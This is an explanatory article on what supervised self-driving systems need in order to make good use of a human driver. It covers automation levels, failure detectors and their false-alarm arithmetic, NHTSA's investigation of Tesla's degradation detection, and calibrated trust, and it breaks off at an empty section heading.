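# What a self-driving system needs in order to make good use of a supervising driver

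## The supervising driver and what the car must be able to do

A supervised self-driving system steers a car and controls its speed while a person sits behind the wheel, ready to correct the system or take over. Cameras, often with radar, sense the road ahead, and software uses their data to steer, brake and accelerate. The driver is needed because the software cannot handle everything that happens on a road. Carmakers show little sign of abandoning this arrangement. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry concentrating on "Level 2+" systems, which imitate the performance of the next level up while the driver still supervises.

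The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. They run from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. The standard breaks driving into parts, mainly steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. Each level divides those parts differently between person and system.

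### Who watches the road

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest. Above all, the driver must watch the road throughout, because, according to SAE International, there are events that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to, and somebody has to deal with them. The driver also judges whether the road is suitable for switching the system on, and takes over immediately whenever necessary. The definition does not require the system to warn the driver. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman explains that noticing the problem is therefore the driver's job, and that after a crash people often presume the driver was responsible, even if the automation was steering.

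At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must stay "receptive". SAE International explains this term with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can hear and respond to without having watched it. When a Level 3 system nears the edge of its conditions or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds after that. Some failures come without a request. If a tyre bursts, for example, the driver should feel the car pull to one side and respond. The person can ignore both the road and the alarms only at Level 4 and above, because at those levels the system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

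In *Levels of Automation*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request". NHTSA also tells American buyers that every car now on sale needs the driver's full attention at all times. According to Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

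Responsibility in this sense is a role in operating the car. SAE International calls its levels technical rather than legal, and each country's law determines who pays or stands trial after a crash. A driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver, so a level indicates who should be watching but doesn't guarantee that anyone is. Levels also apply to individual features, and one car may have several. For example, a car might have a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a Level 2 feature for faster traffic, so the driver may look away while using the first but must watch the road while using the second. Drivers can easily get confused. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a driver who brakes too late because they wrongly believe the distance-keeping system is on.

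Every system up to Level 4 is designed for certain operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is meant to work (engineers say "operational design domain"). These might be motorways in fair weather with clear lane markings. Level 3 systems must check these limits and enforce them. In an example from SAE International, a system uses its map and the car in front to get through a short stretch of worn lane lines, then asks the driver to take over when a longer stretch follows. The standard does not require Level 2 systems to enforce their limits, and the checking can fall to a driver who has no way to do it. Koopman asks how faded the paint must be before the camera can no longer track it, and how the driver could tell. He attributes many severe crashes to drivers who left a Level 2 system engaged outside its operating conditions, and argues that the car should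 enforce the limits itself.

A silent failure is one that the system does not notice or does not report, so the driver gets no warning. When a lane camera breaks, a well-designed car displays a fault message and switches off its automated steering, so the driver knows something has changed. But if the software mistakes a stopped van for roadside clutter, the car keeps driving towards the van without a warning. SAE International's definition of a "system failure" excludes momentary lapses like this at Level 2 when they come from the design's inherent limits. This is consistent, because the supervising driver is there to catch them. A system can therefore be working properly under the standard while it drives towards the van.

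### Why a human back-up is not automatically useful

Suppose a car makes one error every 10,000 miles that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. At an average of 40 miles an hour, that is one error in 250 hours of driving. To prevent the crash, the driver has to notice the error, understand what it calls for, and act, all within a few seconds. The chances of completing each step multiply, so a driver who manages each one nine times in ten catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 73 per cent. If the same driver notices only half of the errors, the share caught falls to about 40 per cent, and the other 60 per cent end in crashes.

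The number of crashes depends on both how many errors the car makes and what share of them the driver catches, so a better system can crash more often if its driver catches a smaller share. In an invented example, a car makes ten serious errors in 100,000 miles and its driver catches eight, so two crashes result. If engineers halve the errors to five, and the driver, who now sees fewer errors, catches only half of them, 2.5 crashes result over the same distance. Koopman uses stop signs to explain why the driver might catch a smaller share. A car that stops at only every other sign keeps its driver ready to brake at all of them, but he finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready at the thousandth sign after the car has stopped correctly at 999 in a row.

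Warnings change the sum. If the car detects eight errors in ten early enough to warn, and the driver handles 95 per cent of the errors that come with a warning and 40 per cent of the silent ones, then 1.6 errors in ten get through instead of six. Three-quarters of those that remain are silent failures. (The sum ignores false alarms, which have a cost of their own.)

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before cars could steer themselves. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The largest of these is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively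 watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Skill also decays without practice, so a once expert operator may be a novice again by the time of an emergency, when the task is harder than usual. An operator who takes over also needs a feel for what the process is doing, which plant operators used to get by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

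A supervising driver can see the road directly and has more to look at than a control-room operator watching a steady dial. But the driver has only seconds to respond, while the plant operator often had minutes. For very fast failures, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, and not building the process at all if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

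Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can "camouflage" a developing failure by correcting for it until correction no longer works. Her point applies almost unchanged to cars. In an example from SAE International, a sticking brake pulls the car to the left, and the driver notices the drift and corrects it. If a lane-centring system steers against the pull without alerting the driver, the driver may feel nothing until the system reaches the limit of its steering authority, and then has to deal with the whole problem at once.

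### Requirements from research on teamwork and shared control

Bainbridge's paper is mostly about what goes wrong. Later researchers tried to specify what a machine would need to work well with a person. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic properties. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need. They argued that many automated systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines.

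Two years later the psychologist Gary Klein, with Woods and three other colleagues, expanded this into ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started from how people work together. Team members agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a common aim and to give notice if they can no longer do their part. They also behave predictably, accept direction, and keep correcting their shared understanding of the situation. The ten challenges for machines are to enter into such an agreement, model the other participants, be predictable, be directable, make their status and intentions obvious, interpret the signals of others, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and limit the effort of coordinating.

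Goal negotiation and joint planning matter less in a car, where the driver picks the destination and most of the plan is to follow a lane. Several of the others apply directly to driving. A system that can no longer do its part should warn the driver, preferably before it fails, and should have some way to check that the driver noticed. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called the man to check. A car without driver monitoring (sensors for the driver's gaze, hands, posture or alertness) likewise cannot tell whether the driver has seen a symbol on the dashboard.

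Klein and colleagues' treatment of attention is the most useful part for a car designer. Engineers usually set an alarm to sound when some measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues objected that a rigid threshold ignores context and so tends to trip too early or too late, which produces a machine that either interrupts constantly or stays silent until the trouble is acute. An alarm might, for example, sound whenever the software's confidence in the lane markings drops below 60 per cent. On a straight, empty road with worn paint, it will sound for miles while the driver has nothing to do. On a fast bend, it may sound only one second before the car leaves its lane. The same threshold can therefore give completely different lead times, where lead time is the time between a warning and the moment when it would be too late to act. Klein and colleagues largely left open how to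 do better. Their paper is a research agenda argued from observation of human teams, and it contains no test of a better alarm.

Lex Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, reached similar requirements by building a car. His prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed seven principles: keep the driver involved; let every component learn from data; sense the driver's state; use the car's perception to inform the driver as well as to steer; adapt each car to its own driver; communicate flaws instead of hiding them; and judge the experience as a whole rather than component by component.

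Fridman's table of required performance applies these principles to fifteen technologies, rating the performance each one needs as "good" or "exceptional". An exceptional technology has to solve the rarest one per cent of situations, which a good one need not. Eleven of the technologies, including scene perception, mapping, motion control and planning, must be exceptional in a car that drives without human help but only good in one that shares the work with a driver. The ratings are reversed for the other four: driver sensing, communication with the driver, collaboration and personalisation.

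The ratings are Fridman's judgement, not measurements, and two points in the table seem questionable. If perception may leave one per cent of situations unsolved, the system has to recognise those situations as they arise, or it will fail without warning the driver. The table has no row for this ability, although Fridman writes elsewhere in the paper that perception should inform the driver of the system's limitations. The table also requires only "good" performance from the shared car on "safe harbor", presumably the ability to reach a safe stop. That seems too lenient, because the car needs this ability most when the driver has fallen asleep or fainted and can't help.

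The two accounts disagree about personalisation. Fridman wants a car that starts to depart from its factory behaviour on the first drive and comes to reflect its owner. Klein and colleagues warned that a more adaptable machine can be less predictable, and that people may hesitate to adapt to something that keeps adapting to them. This reflects a larger disagreement about whether shared control is worth attempting. Fridman thinks perfect driving is clearly harder to achieve than perfect management of a person's trust and attention. Bainbridge's work gives reason to doubt that managing trust and attention is the easier problem.

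### Six capabilities

Together, the arithmetic of the missed error and the two sets of requirements suggest six things that a car must be able to do if its driver is to be useful. Verbs like "know" are shorthand here for one of the car's components computing an estimate and other components acting on it.

1. Knowing when it is likely to fail. A failure detector estimates, during the drive, how likely a serious error is in the near future. Without one, every failure that the driver does not spot unaided is silent.
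2. Telling the driver. The display, sounds and behaviour of the car should lead to calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its real ability in the present situation warrants.
3. Knowing whether the driver is ready. A warning that suits a driver with eyes on the road may come too late for one who is reading a message.
4. Asking for help. The request has to come early enough, concern something the driver can actually do, and be rare enough that drivers still respond to it.
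5. Handing over or stopping safely. Control must pass to the driver without a lurch or a gap, and if nobody takes it, the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping by itself.
6. Taking direction and learning from correction. The driver should be able to adjust what the car does without a struggle, and the same correction should not be necessary every day.

An ordinary drive home can require all of them. A woman is on the motorway on a wet November evening with a Level 2 system engaged. Spray and headlight glare begin to hide the lane markings, and the failure detector's estimate of the chance of an error in the next half-minute rises. The display draws the lane lines that the car is tracking, and the left one now appears broken and pale. This would show her that the car is losing track of that line, but she is searching the centre screen for a podcast. The camera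 above the steering wheel detects that her eyes have been off the road for three seconds.

Half a mile ahead, cones shift the traffic across the old markings. At 70 miles an hour, the car will reach them in about 26 seconds. It uses a chime and a short spoken message to tell the driver that the lane moves to the right and she needs to steer, which is much more helpful than a red symbol and a buzzer. She looks up, sees the cones and takes the wheel, and the system gradually reduces its own steering as she takes over. If she had been unconscious, the car would have had to slow down with its hazard lights flashing and stop somewhere less dangerous than the entrance to the roadworks.

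Beyond the cones she switches the system on again. It holds the exact centre of the lane, closer to a line of lorries than she likes, so she nudges the wheel to the left. A system that cancels at any touch of the wheel would now stop steering, perhaps without her noticing. One that can treat her nudge as a correction moves over by a foot and keeps steering, and the next evening it leaves the lorries more room from the start.

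## Knowing when it is likely to fail

The car in the roadworks example could warn its driver about the cones only because its failure detector had estimated that the steering software was about to fail. The detector runs alongside the driving software. Several times a second, it uses some combination of camera images, the planned path, the car's speed and the internal activity of the driving network to compute a score, such as the chance of a serious error in the next five seconds. When the score passes a threshold, the car warns the driver, slows down, or both.

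Errors often leave little trace for a detector to find. In older designs, one program lists the objects ahead and passes the list to another, so engineers can check the list for signs of error, such as an object that keeps appearing and vanishing. Many newer systems instead use an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns camera images more or less directly into a planned path. That path may be the model's only output, and it can look smooth even when it runs into a stopped van.

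Lead time, detection rate and false-alarm rate describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of failures that it flags in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments (or miles) that it flags by mistake. Lowering the score needed to trigger an alarm catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Researchers who want to compare detectors without picking a threshold often use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen safe moment. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

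### What the score should mean

If the score is meant as a probability, it should be calibrated. Write *r* for the score and let *E* equal 1 if a serious error follows within the next few seconds, and 0 if not. The detector is calibrated when

$$P(E = 1 \mid r = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

In words: of all the moments when the detector puts the risk at 20 per cent, an error should follow in 20 per cent. To measure how far a detector falls short, engineers sort its scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin, $\bar r_b$, with the share of moments in that bin that really led to an error, $f_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of moments $n_b$ in each bin out of $N$ in all:

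$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar r_b - f_b \rvert$$

Suppose a detector estimated the chance of an error at about 20 per cent for each of 1,000 moments, and errors followed 320 of them. The actual error rate was 32 per cent, so the gap in that bin is about 12 percentage points, and the detector is overconfident about the car's driving.

Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If serious errors occur in one mile out of 10,000, a detector that puts the risk at 0.01 per cent on every mile is perfectly calibrated, but it can't warn the driver which miles are dangerous. A useful detector also has to separate dangerous moments from safe ones, and AUROC measures how well it does this. Even a risk score that is right on average over a year of driving may be slightly too high in sunshine and far too low in fog, when the driver needs it most.

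### Checking the sensors

The simplest detectors check the quality of the driving software's input rather than the software itself. Low sun turns part of the camera image pure white, fog reduces the contrast, and a splash of mud stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past. A program can count the white pixels, measure the contrast and search for patches that never change, or engineers can train a network on images that people have labelled as foggy, dazzled or dirty. If the car has radar, its readings can also be compared with the camera's. If the radar detects a solid object 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. The detectors usually output a state for each sensor, such as clear, degraded or blocked.

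These checks can detect a blinded camera, but not software that misreads a clear image. The software may take the stopped van for roadside clutter even when the van is in perfect focus on a bright day and every sensor check passes. The checks also miss glare that covers only the small part of the image containing the van, because the picture as a whole still scores well. A car can drive into a bank of dust or turn into a low sun within a second or two, so a check that needs several seconds of poor images will report the problem too late.

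### Measuring how much the answers spread

Another family of methods looks for doubt in the driving network itself. Engineers train several copies of the network, each from a different random starting point, and feed them all the same camera images. On a familiar stretch of road the copies should plan nearly the same path. Where the training data gave them little guidance, their paths should fan out. The detector's score is the spread, for instance the average squared distance of the *M* planned paths $y_m$ from their mean:

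$$u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert y_m - \bar y \rVert^2$$

Running several full networks in a car takes a lot of computing power. A less demanding version uses one network with a random element and samples it repeatedly. Some designs switch off a random selection of the network's units on each run. Others use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path, so different noise can lead to different paths.

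*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests EnDfuser, a diffusion-based driving system, in a simulator. The system processed about 29 frames a second with two refinement steps and about 15 with sixteen, for almost the same driving score, so the amount of computation is manageable. It is less clear what the spread among its plans measures. Across the simulated towns, planned speeds regularly varied widely around junctions and bends, and in one town they did so along long stretches of road. Some of that variation may well reflect danger, but several speeds can be reasonable at a junction, and a spread among reasonable plans does not indicate a coming error.

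The same paper gives an example of the opposite fault. EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn, ignored a vehicle to its right and hit it, and the researchers could not detect a spike in uncertainty beforehand. Confident errors like this are the main weakness of the approach. Samples from one network share its blind spots, and separately trained copies share their training data. If that data contains few vans stopped at an odd angle, all the copies may mistake such a van for clutter and therefore agree. One crash doesn't show how common these errors are, but it does show that a narrow spread doesn't prove the plan is safe.

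### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

A detector can also measure how unusual the current scene is, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. During development, engineers record what the network normally receives or computes and fit a statistical model to it. On the road, the detector uses that model to estimate how improbable each new scene is. SelfOracle, an older tool that newer papers still use for comparison, trains a network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary road scenes, then treats a badly rebuilt image as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

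The method's assumption that the driving network errs in unfamiliar scenes and not in familiar ones is only partly true. A lorry covered with a giant photograph of a beach is unfamiliar but harmless. The network might instead misjudge an ordinary van on an ordinary road.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect failures of an end-to-end driving model called VAD from its internal state. The monitors compressed that state to 128 numbers and scored how improbable those numbers were. The study counted a moment as a failure if the path planned for the next three seconds strayed on average more than two metres from the path the human expert had driven, or if it led to a collision that the expert's path avoided. A monitor that read the model's front-camera features scored an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level, and one that read the model's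 internal bird's-eye view of the scene scored 0.526.

According to the audit, the much higher scores under other definitions of failure deserve suspicion. One definition counts disagreement over the car's heading as failure, and such disagreement is rare on straight roads and common in turns. A detector given only the navigation command, such as turn left or go straight on, reached an AUROC of 0.795 under this definition. Most of the more elaborate monitors' apparent skill came from telling turns apart from straight driving, and a warning at every turn would be of little use to a driver. Adding the network's internal state to simpler information raised the score slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

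The audit covers one driving model, VAD, and its first definition of failure is broad, since a path two metres from the expert's may be safe. For a monitor that performs at chance, a companion measure called average precision roughly equals the share of failures. Here it was 0.31, which suggests that nearly a third of the moments counted as failures. Serious errors on real roads are thousands of times rarer. Even so, the finding about turns probably applies well beyond VAD, because anyone can get an impressive score by mixing easy situations with hard ones.

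### Letting two systems argue

Copies of one network tend to share their mistakes, so an obvious improvement is to compare two systems that different people built in different ways. Fridman used this idea, under the name "arguing machines", both in a Tesla with its Autopilot system and in his own prototype. The two systems being compared each compute a steering angle from the view of the road, and a large difference between the angles is the signal to bring in the driver. In the prototype, the second system was an end-to-end network that learned by imitating the driver's steering whenever a person was in control.

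The detector only has to identify when the two systems disagree, not which one is right. This suits a supervised car well, because a competent driver is already behind the wheel to decide. Comparing the systems also makes some confident errors detectable for the first time. If the main system steers towards the van and the second steers round it, their steering angles diverge regardless of either system's confidence.

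Comparing the main system with a second one cannot reveal errors that both make. Suppose the main system makes 100 serious errors and the second would make the same mistake in 30 of them. No choice of threshold can then lift the detection rate above 70 per cent. Two systems that depend on the same dazzled camera may share far more errors than that. The systems can also differ when neither is wrong. One may take a bend wide and the other tight, and on a narrow road this looks much like a difference caused by an error. With steering in particular, the warning may come late, because two systems that both plan to go straight on will agree until one of them begins to swerve.

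Fridman's work is from the late 2010s, and he left the technical details of the method to a separate paper. In addition to disagreement, his prototype used a single estimate of risk that combined the outputs of its road-facing and driver-facing cameras. The estimate could rise because a pedestrian was near the car or because the driver kept glancing at a phone.

### Learning from drivers' interventions

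Every time a supervising driver takes over, the car records an example of a situation in which the driver wanted the automation to stop. Engineers can collect the seconds of video and sensor data before each takeover and train a network to distinguish them from uneventful driving. On the road, the network uses the latest few seconds of data to estimate the chance that the driver will soon intervene. Engineers don't have to define failure in advance, and the examples come from real roads instead of a simulator.

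Driver takeovers are flawed labels for failure. Drivers also take over because their exit is coming up, because the car is driving slowly behind a tractor, or because they feel like driving, so the network learns to predict many events that have nothing to do with danger. The labels miss every error that the driver failed to notice, unless it ended in a crash. A detector would be most valuable for these errors, but a network trained this way may learn to treat them as normal driving. Software updates add another difficulty, because takeovers from an older version reflect mistakes that the current one may no longer make.

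*BATON* (2026), a benchmark of everyday driving, tests how well models can predict changes of control between driver and automation up to three seconds ahead, using drivers whose data the models did not learn from. With one false alarm allowed per hour of driving, the best model on the easiest task caught 28 per cent of the changes. On the other tasks, the best results were 7 per cent and 2 per cent. Allowing four times as many false alarms, from one every two hours to two every hour, raised the best detection rate on the easiest task only from 27 to 32 per cent. Some changes of control seem to follow clear signs, but most follow almost none that these models can use.

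The lead times were short as well. At one false alarm per hour, the best model gave at least two seconds' notice of 24 per cent of the changes, and the full three seconds for 12 per cent. This kind of predictor might also react to the driver instead of the road. A network that detects a hand moving towards the wheel can predict a takeover very well, but its warning is of no use to a driver who is already taking over. In the BATON results, adding data on the driver's posture made little difference on the easiest task.

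### How early a warning can come

Researchers who work on predicting crashes directly have to decide when the danger begins, and the usual answer is a matter of convention. In *EvoEye* (2026), which trains a safety monitor in simulation, a moment at time *t* counts as unsafe if a collision follows within a fixed horizon of *H* seconds:

$$y_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad 0 < t_{\text{collision}} - t \le H$$

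With a three-second horizon, every moment in the last three seconds before an impact counts as unsafe. A monitor that raises an alarm only 0.1 seconds before the impact has therefore labelled an unsafe moment correctly, but too late for the driver to act. The paper acknowledges that the fixed horizon "does not guarantee sufficient time for safety intervention". Because a detection rate for a three-second horizon doesn't show how much warning the driver gets, a buyer or regulator should ask for both the detection rate and the lead time.

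The earliest warnings are also the least reliable. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) trains a model to predict when a crash will occur and tests it on two collections of crash videos, from one and a half seconds before the crash up to the crash itself. With the false-alarm rate held to 1 per cent or less, the model's predictions half a second ahead scored 0.34 on one collection and 0.12 on the other, where a perfect score is 1. The paper describes the model's early predictions as often spurious and those close to the crash as reliable. In half a second, a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 16 metres. A warning that short is useful to an automatic brake, but it gives a distracted driver far too little time to look up and steer.

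Forecasts that are too unreliable to use on the road can still help engineers test a system in simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that ranks moments in simulated drives by their forecast risk so that engineers can concentrate further tests on the riskiest ones. On two end-to-end models, Interfuser and Transfuser, the share of tests that ended in a failure was 129 per cent higher than with randomly chosen moments and 38 per cent higher than with SelfOracle. The gain over random choice was much larger for Interfuser (187 per cent) than for Transfuser (37 per cent). The forecasts are clearly informative, but false alarms do more harm in a car, where each one makes the driver less willing to respond to the next, than in a simulator, where each wastes a few seconds of computing.

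None of these tests reports detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time together for serious errors by an end-to-end model on real roads. BATON comes closest, but its events are changes of control, many of which are presumably harmless.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because serious failures are rare, even a detector much better than any of these can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives a million one-mile stretches of road, 100 of which contain a failure. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the safe stretches. It raises 90 true alarms and, over the 999,900 safe stretches, 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms are real.

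For a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year, that means about 120 alarms a year and roughly one real failure among them. The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *π* for the share of stretches that contain a failure, is

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms alongside its 90 real ones. That is 90 in 999,900 safe miles, or about one every 11,000 miles (0.009 per cent). Its false alarm rate would have to be 111 times lower, while it still caught just as many failures.

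| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Average distance between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 99 miles |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 920 miles |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5,600 miles |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10,000 miles |

The 1 per cent in the example is a fair choice. The strictest limit in the BATON results is one false alarm every two hours. At an average of 40 miles an hour, that is one every 80 miles, or slightly more than 1 per cent of one-mile stretches. For half the alarms to be real, there could be only one false alarm in about 280 hours of driving.

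Failures cluster, so a car can avoid many false alarms by using its detector only in conditions where failures are common. If all 100 failures in the example fell within 10,000 foggy stretches, and the car used the detector only there, the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 99 false alarms and 90 true ones, so almost half the alarms would be real. (In practice the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in fog, since more scenes look bad.) This is a good reason to combine a simple sensor check with a more elaborate risk estimate. The car can also vary its response with the risk score. It can slow down slightly, or fade a lane line on the display, at a level of risk too low to justify a chime. A designer who has only one loud alarm must either accept thousands of false alarms or set the threshold so high that the system misses real failures.

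### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The most detailed public record of a failure detector in cars on the road comes from an unfinished investigation. Tesla sells a supervised system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies entirely on cameras and software. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA's defects office opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031). The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

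On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. In 2024 the agency asked about a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react to poor visibility, but the 2026 version of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* concerns whether the "degradation detection system" fails to recognise when FSD cannot see properly and to give the driver an appropriate, timely warning.

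According to the 2026 summary, Tesla developed this detector when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and sent it to cars as a software update. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved version of the detector the next day. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it.

NHTSA's conclusions so far are provisional. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either detected no degradation or alerted the driver too late to react. In each, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" about both the original detector and the updated one. It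 has not determined that the cars have a defect, and its later letter to Tesla still uses the term "alleged defect".

NHTSA reports that Tesla's analysis concluded the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that Tesla did not expect the improved detector to make a difference in the other six. The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because crash reports leave out the occasions when the detector worked and the driver took over in time. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that crashes may have been under-reported as a result, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

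On 2 July 2026, NHTSA demanded figures from Tesla that could settle how well its system recognises when it is likely to fail. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, several of which cover what a test of a failure detector would measure. In Request 7, NHTSA asks how the system identifies an obstruction to its view, for example by confidence scores, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. Request 13 covers the confidence threshold that triggers each alert to the driver. Request 15 covers two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA wants the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of true alarms, false alarms and missed detections.

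In Request 16, the agency asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes affected the share of real cases the system catches. Any company that tunes a detector to spare its customers false alarms risks missing more real cases. The public record does not show whether Tesla's changes had that effect.

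In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Request 14 of the letter treats this change as a fact and asks for the reasons, along with any study of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they must step in. A quieter alert might make sense if most of the loud ones were false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it. The letter notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not cope with the conditions or that they had to intervene. Nothing public shows that the new alert contributed to a crash, and it cannot have contributed to the fatal one, which happened in November 2023.

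Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in the detector. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. The article also quotes private messages in which Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that the radar available at the time made the combined signal worse. His argument is about which sensors to drive by. Detecting failure is a somewhat different problem, because radar that is too coarse to steer by might still reveal that the camera has missed a vehicle in the glare, though it would also cause more false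 alarms.

Tesla has answered NHTSA, but mostly out of public view. In December 2024 it asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response permanently confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) says the material details what FSD can do in reduced visibility, which would help competitors, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The following summer, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that a later response had no public version. In March 2026, nine days before the agency upgraded the case, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for data on eight incidents.

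Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline to 23 September. Those eight include the requests about alert thresholds, false detections and "Radar Saves Us". The requests about the detector's timing, its error counts and the yellow alert kept the August date. By early December no public version of Tesla's answers seems to have appeared, and NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

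## Telling the driver how far to trust it

A failure detector only produces a score, which the car must turn into something the driver can use. Long before a takeover is necessary, the car can tell the driver four things: how confident it is, what is causing it difficulty (such as glare or missing lane lines), what it perceives, and what it plans to do next. The first two depend on some form of failure detection. The car can show the other two by outlining each vehicle it has detected and drawing a line along its planned path, even when no component has registered a problem.

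### What calibrated trust requires

These signals are meant to produce calibrated trust. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes this using three terms from Lee and See. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how precisely that trust varies with the automation's ability, and specificity is how precisely it varies between parts of the system. A driver whose trust is about right on average over a year, but is the same in sunshine and fog, has poor resolution and trusts the car too much in fog. A driver with good specificity might rely on the lane-keeping while watching closely for stopped vehicles.

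A signal can make a driver trust the system too much or too little. If a confidence display stays green while the software mistakes a stopped van for background clutter, the driver may watch the road less carefully than with no display. If it turns amber at every stretch of worn lane markings that the car handles well, the driver may switch off a system that was helping. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before, though many experiments report it as a success.

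Drivers also learn from experience. Walker, Forster and colleagues argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that the range of situations a driver has met matters as well as the distance travelled, and that malfunctions and recoveries are a fundamental part of experience. But what drivers learn from a failure may not last. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), trust dropped immediately after a failure and then recovered fully. Drivers' monitoring rose when the failure began and fell as soon as it ended. Returning to normal is reasonable after a one-off failure, but not if the car will fail again at the same bend.

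### Expressing doubt or pointing out the hazard

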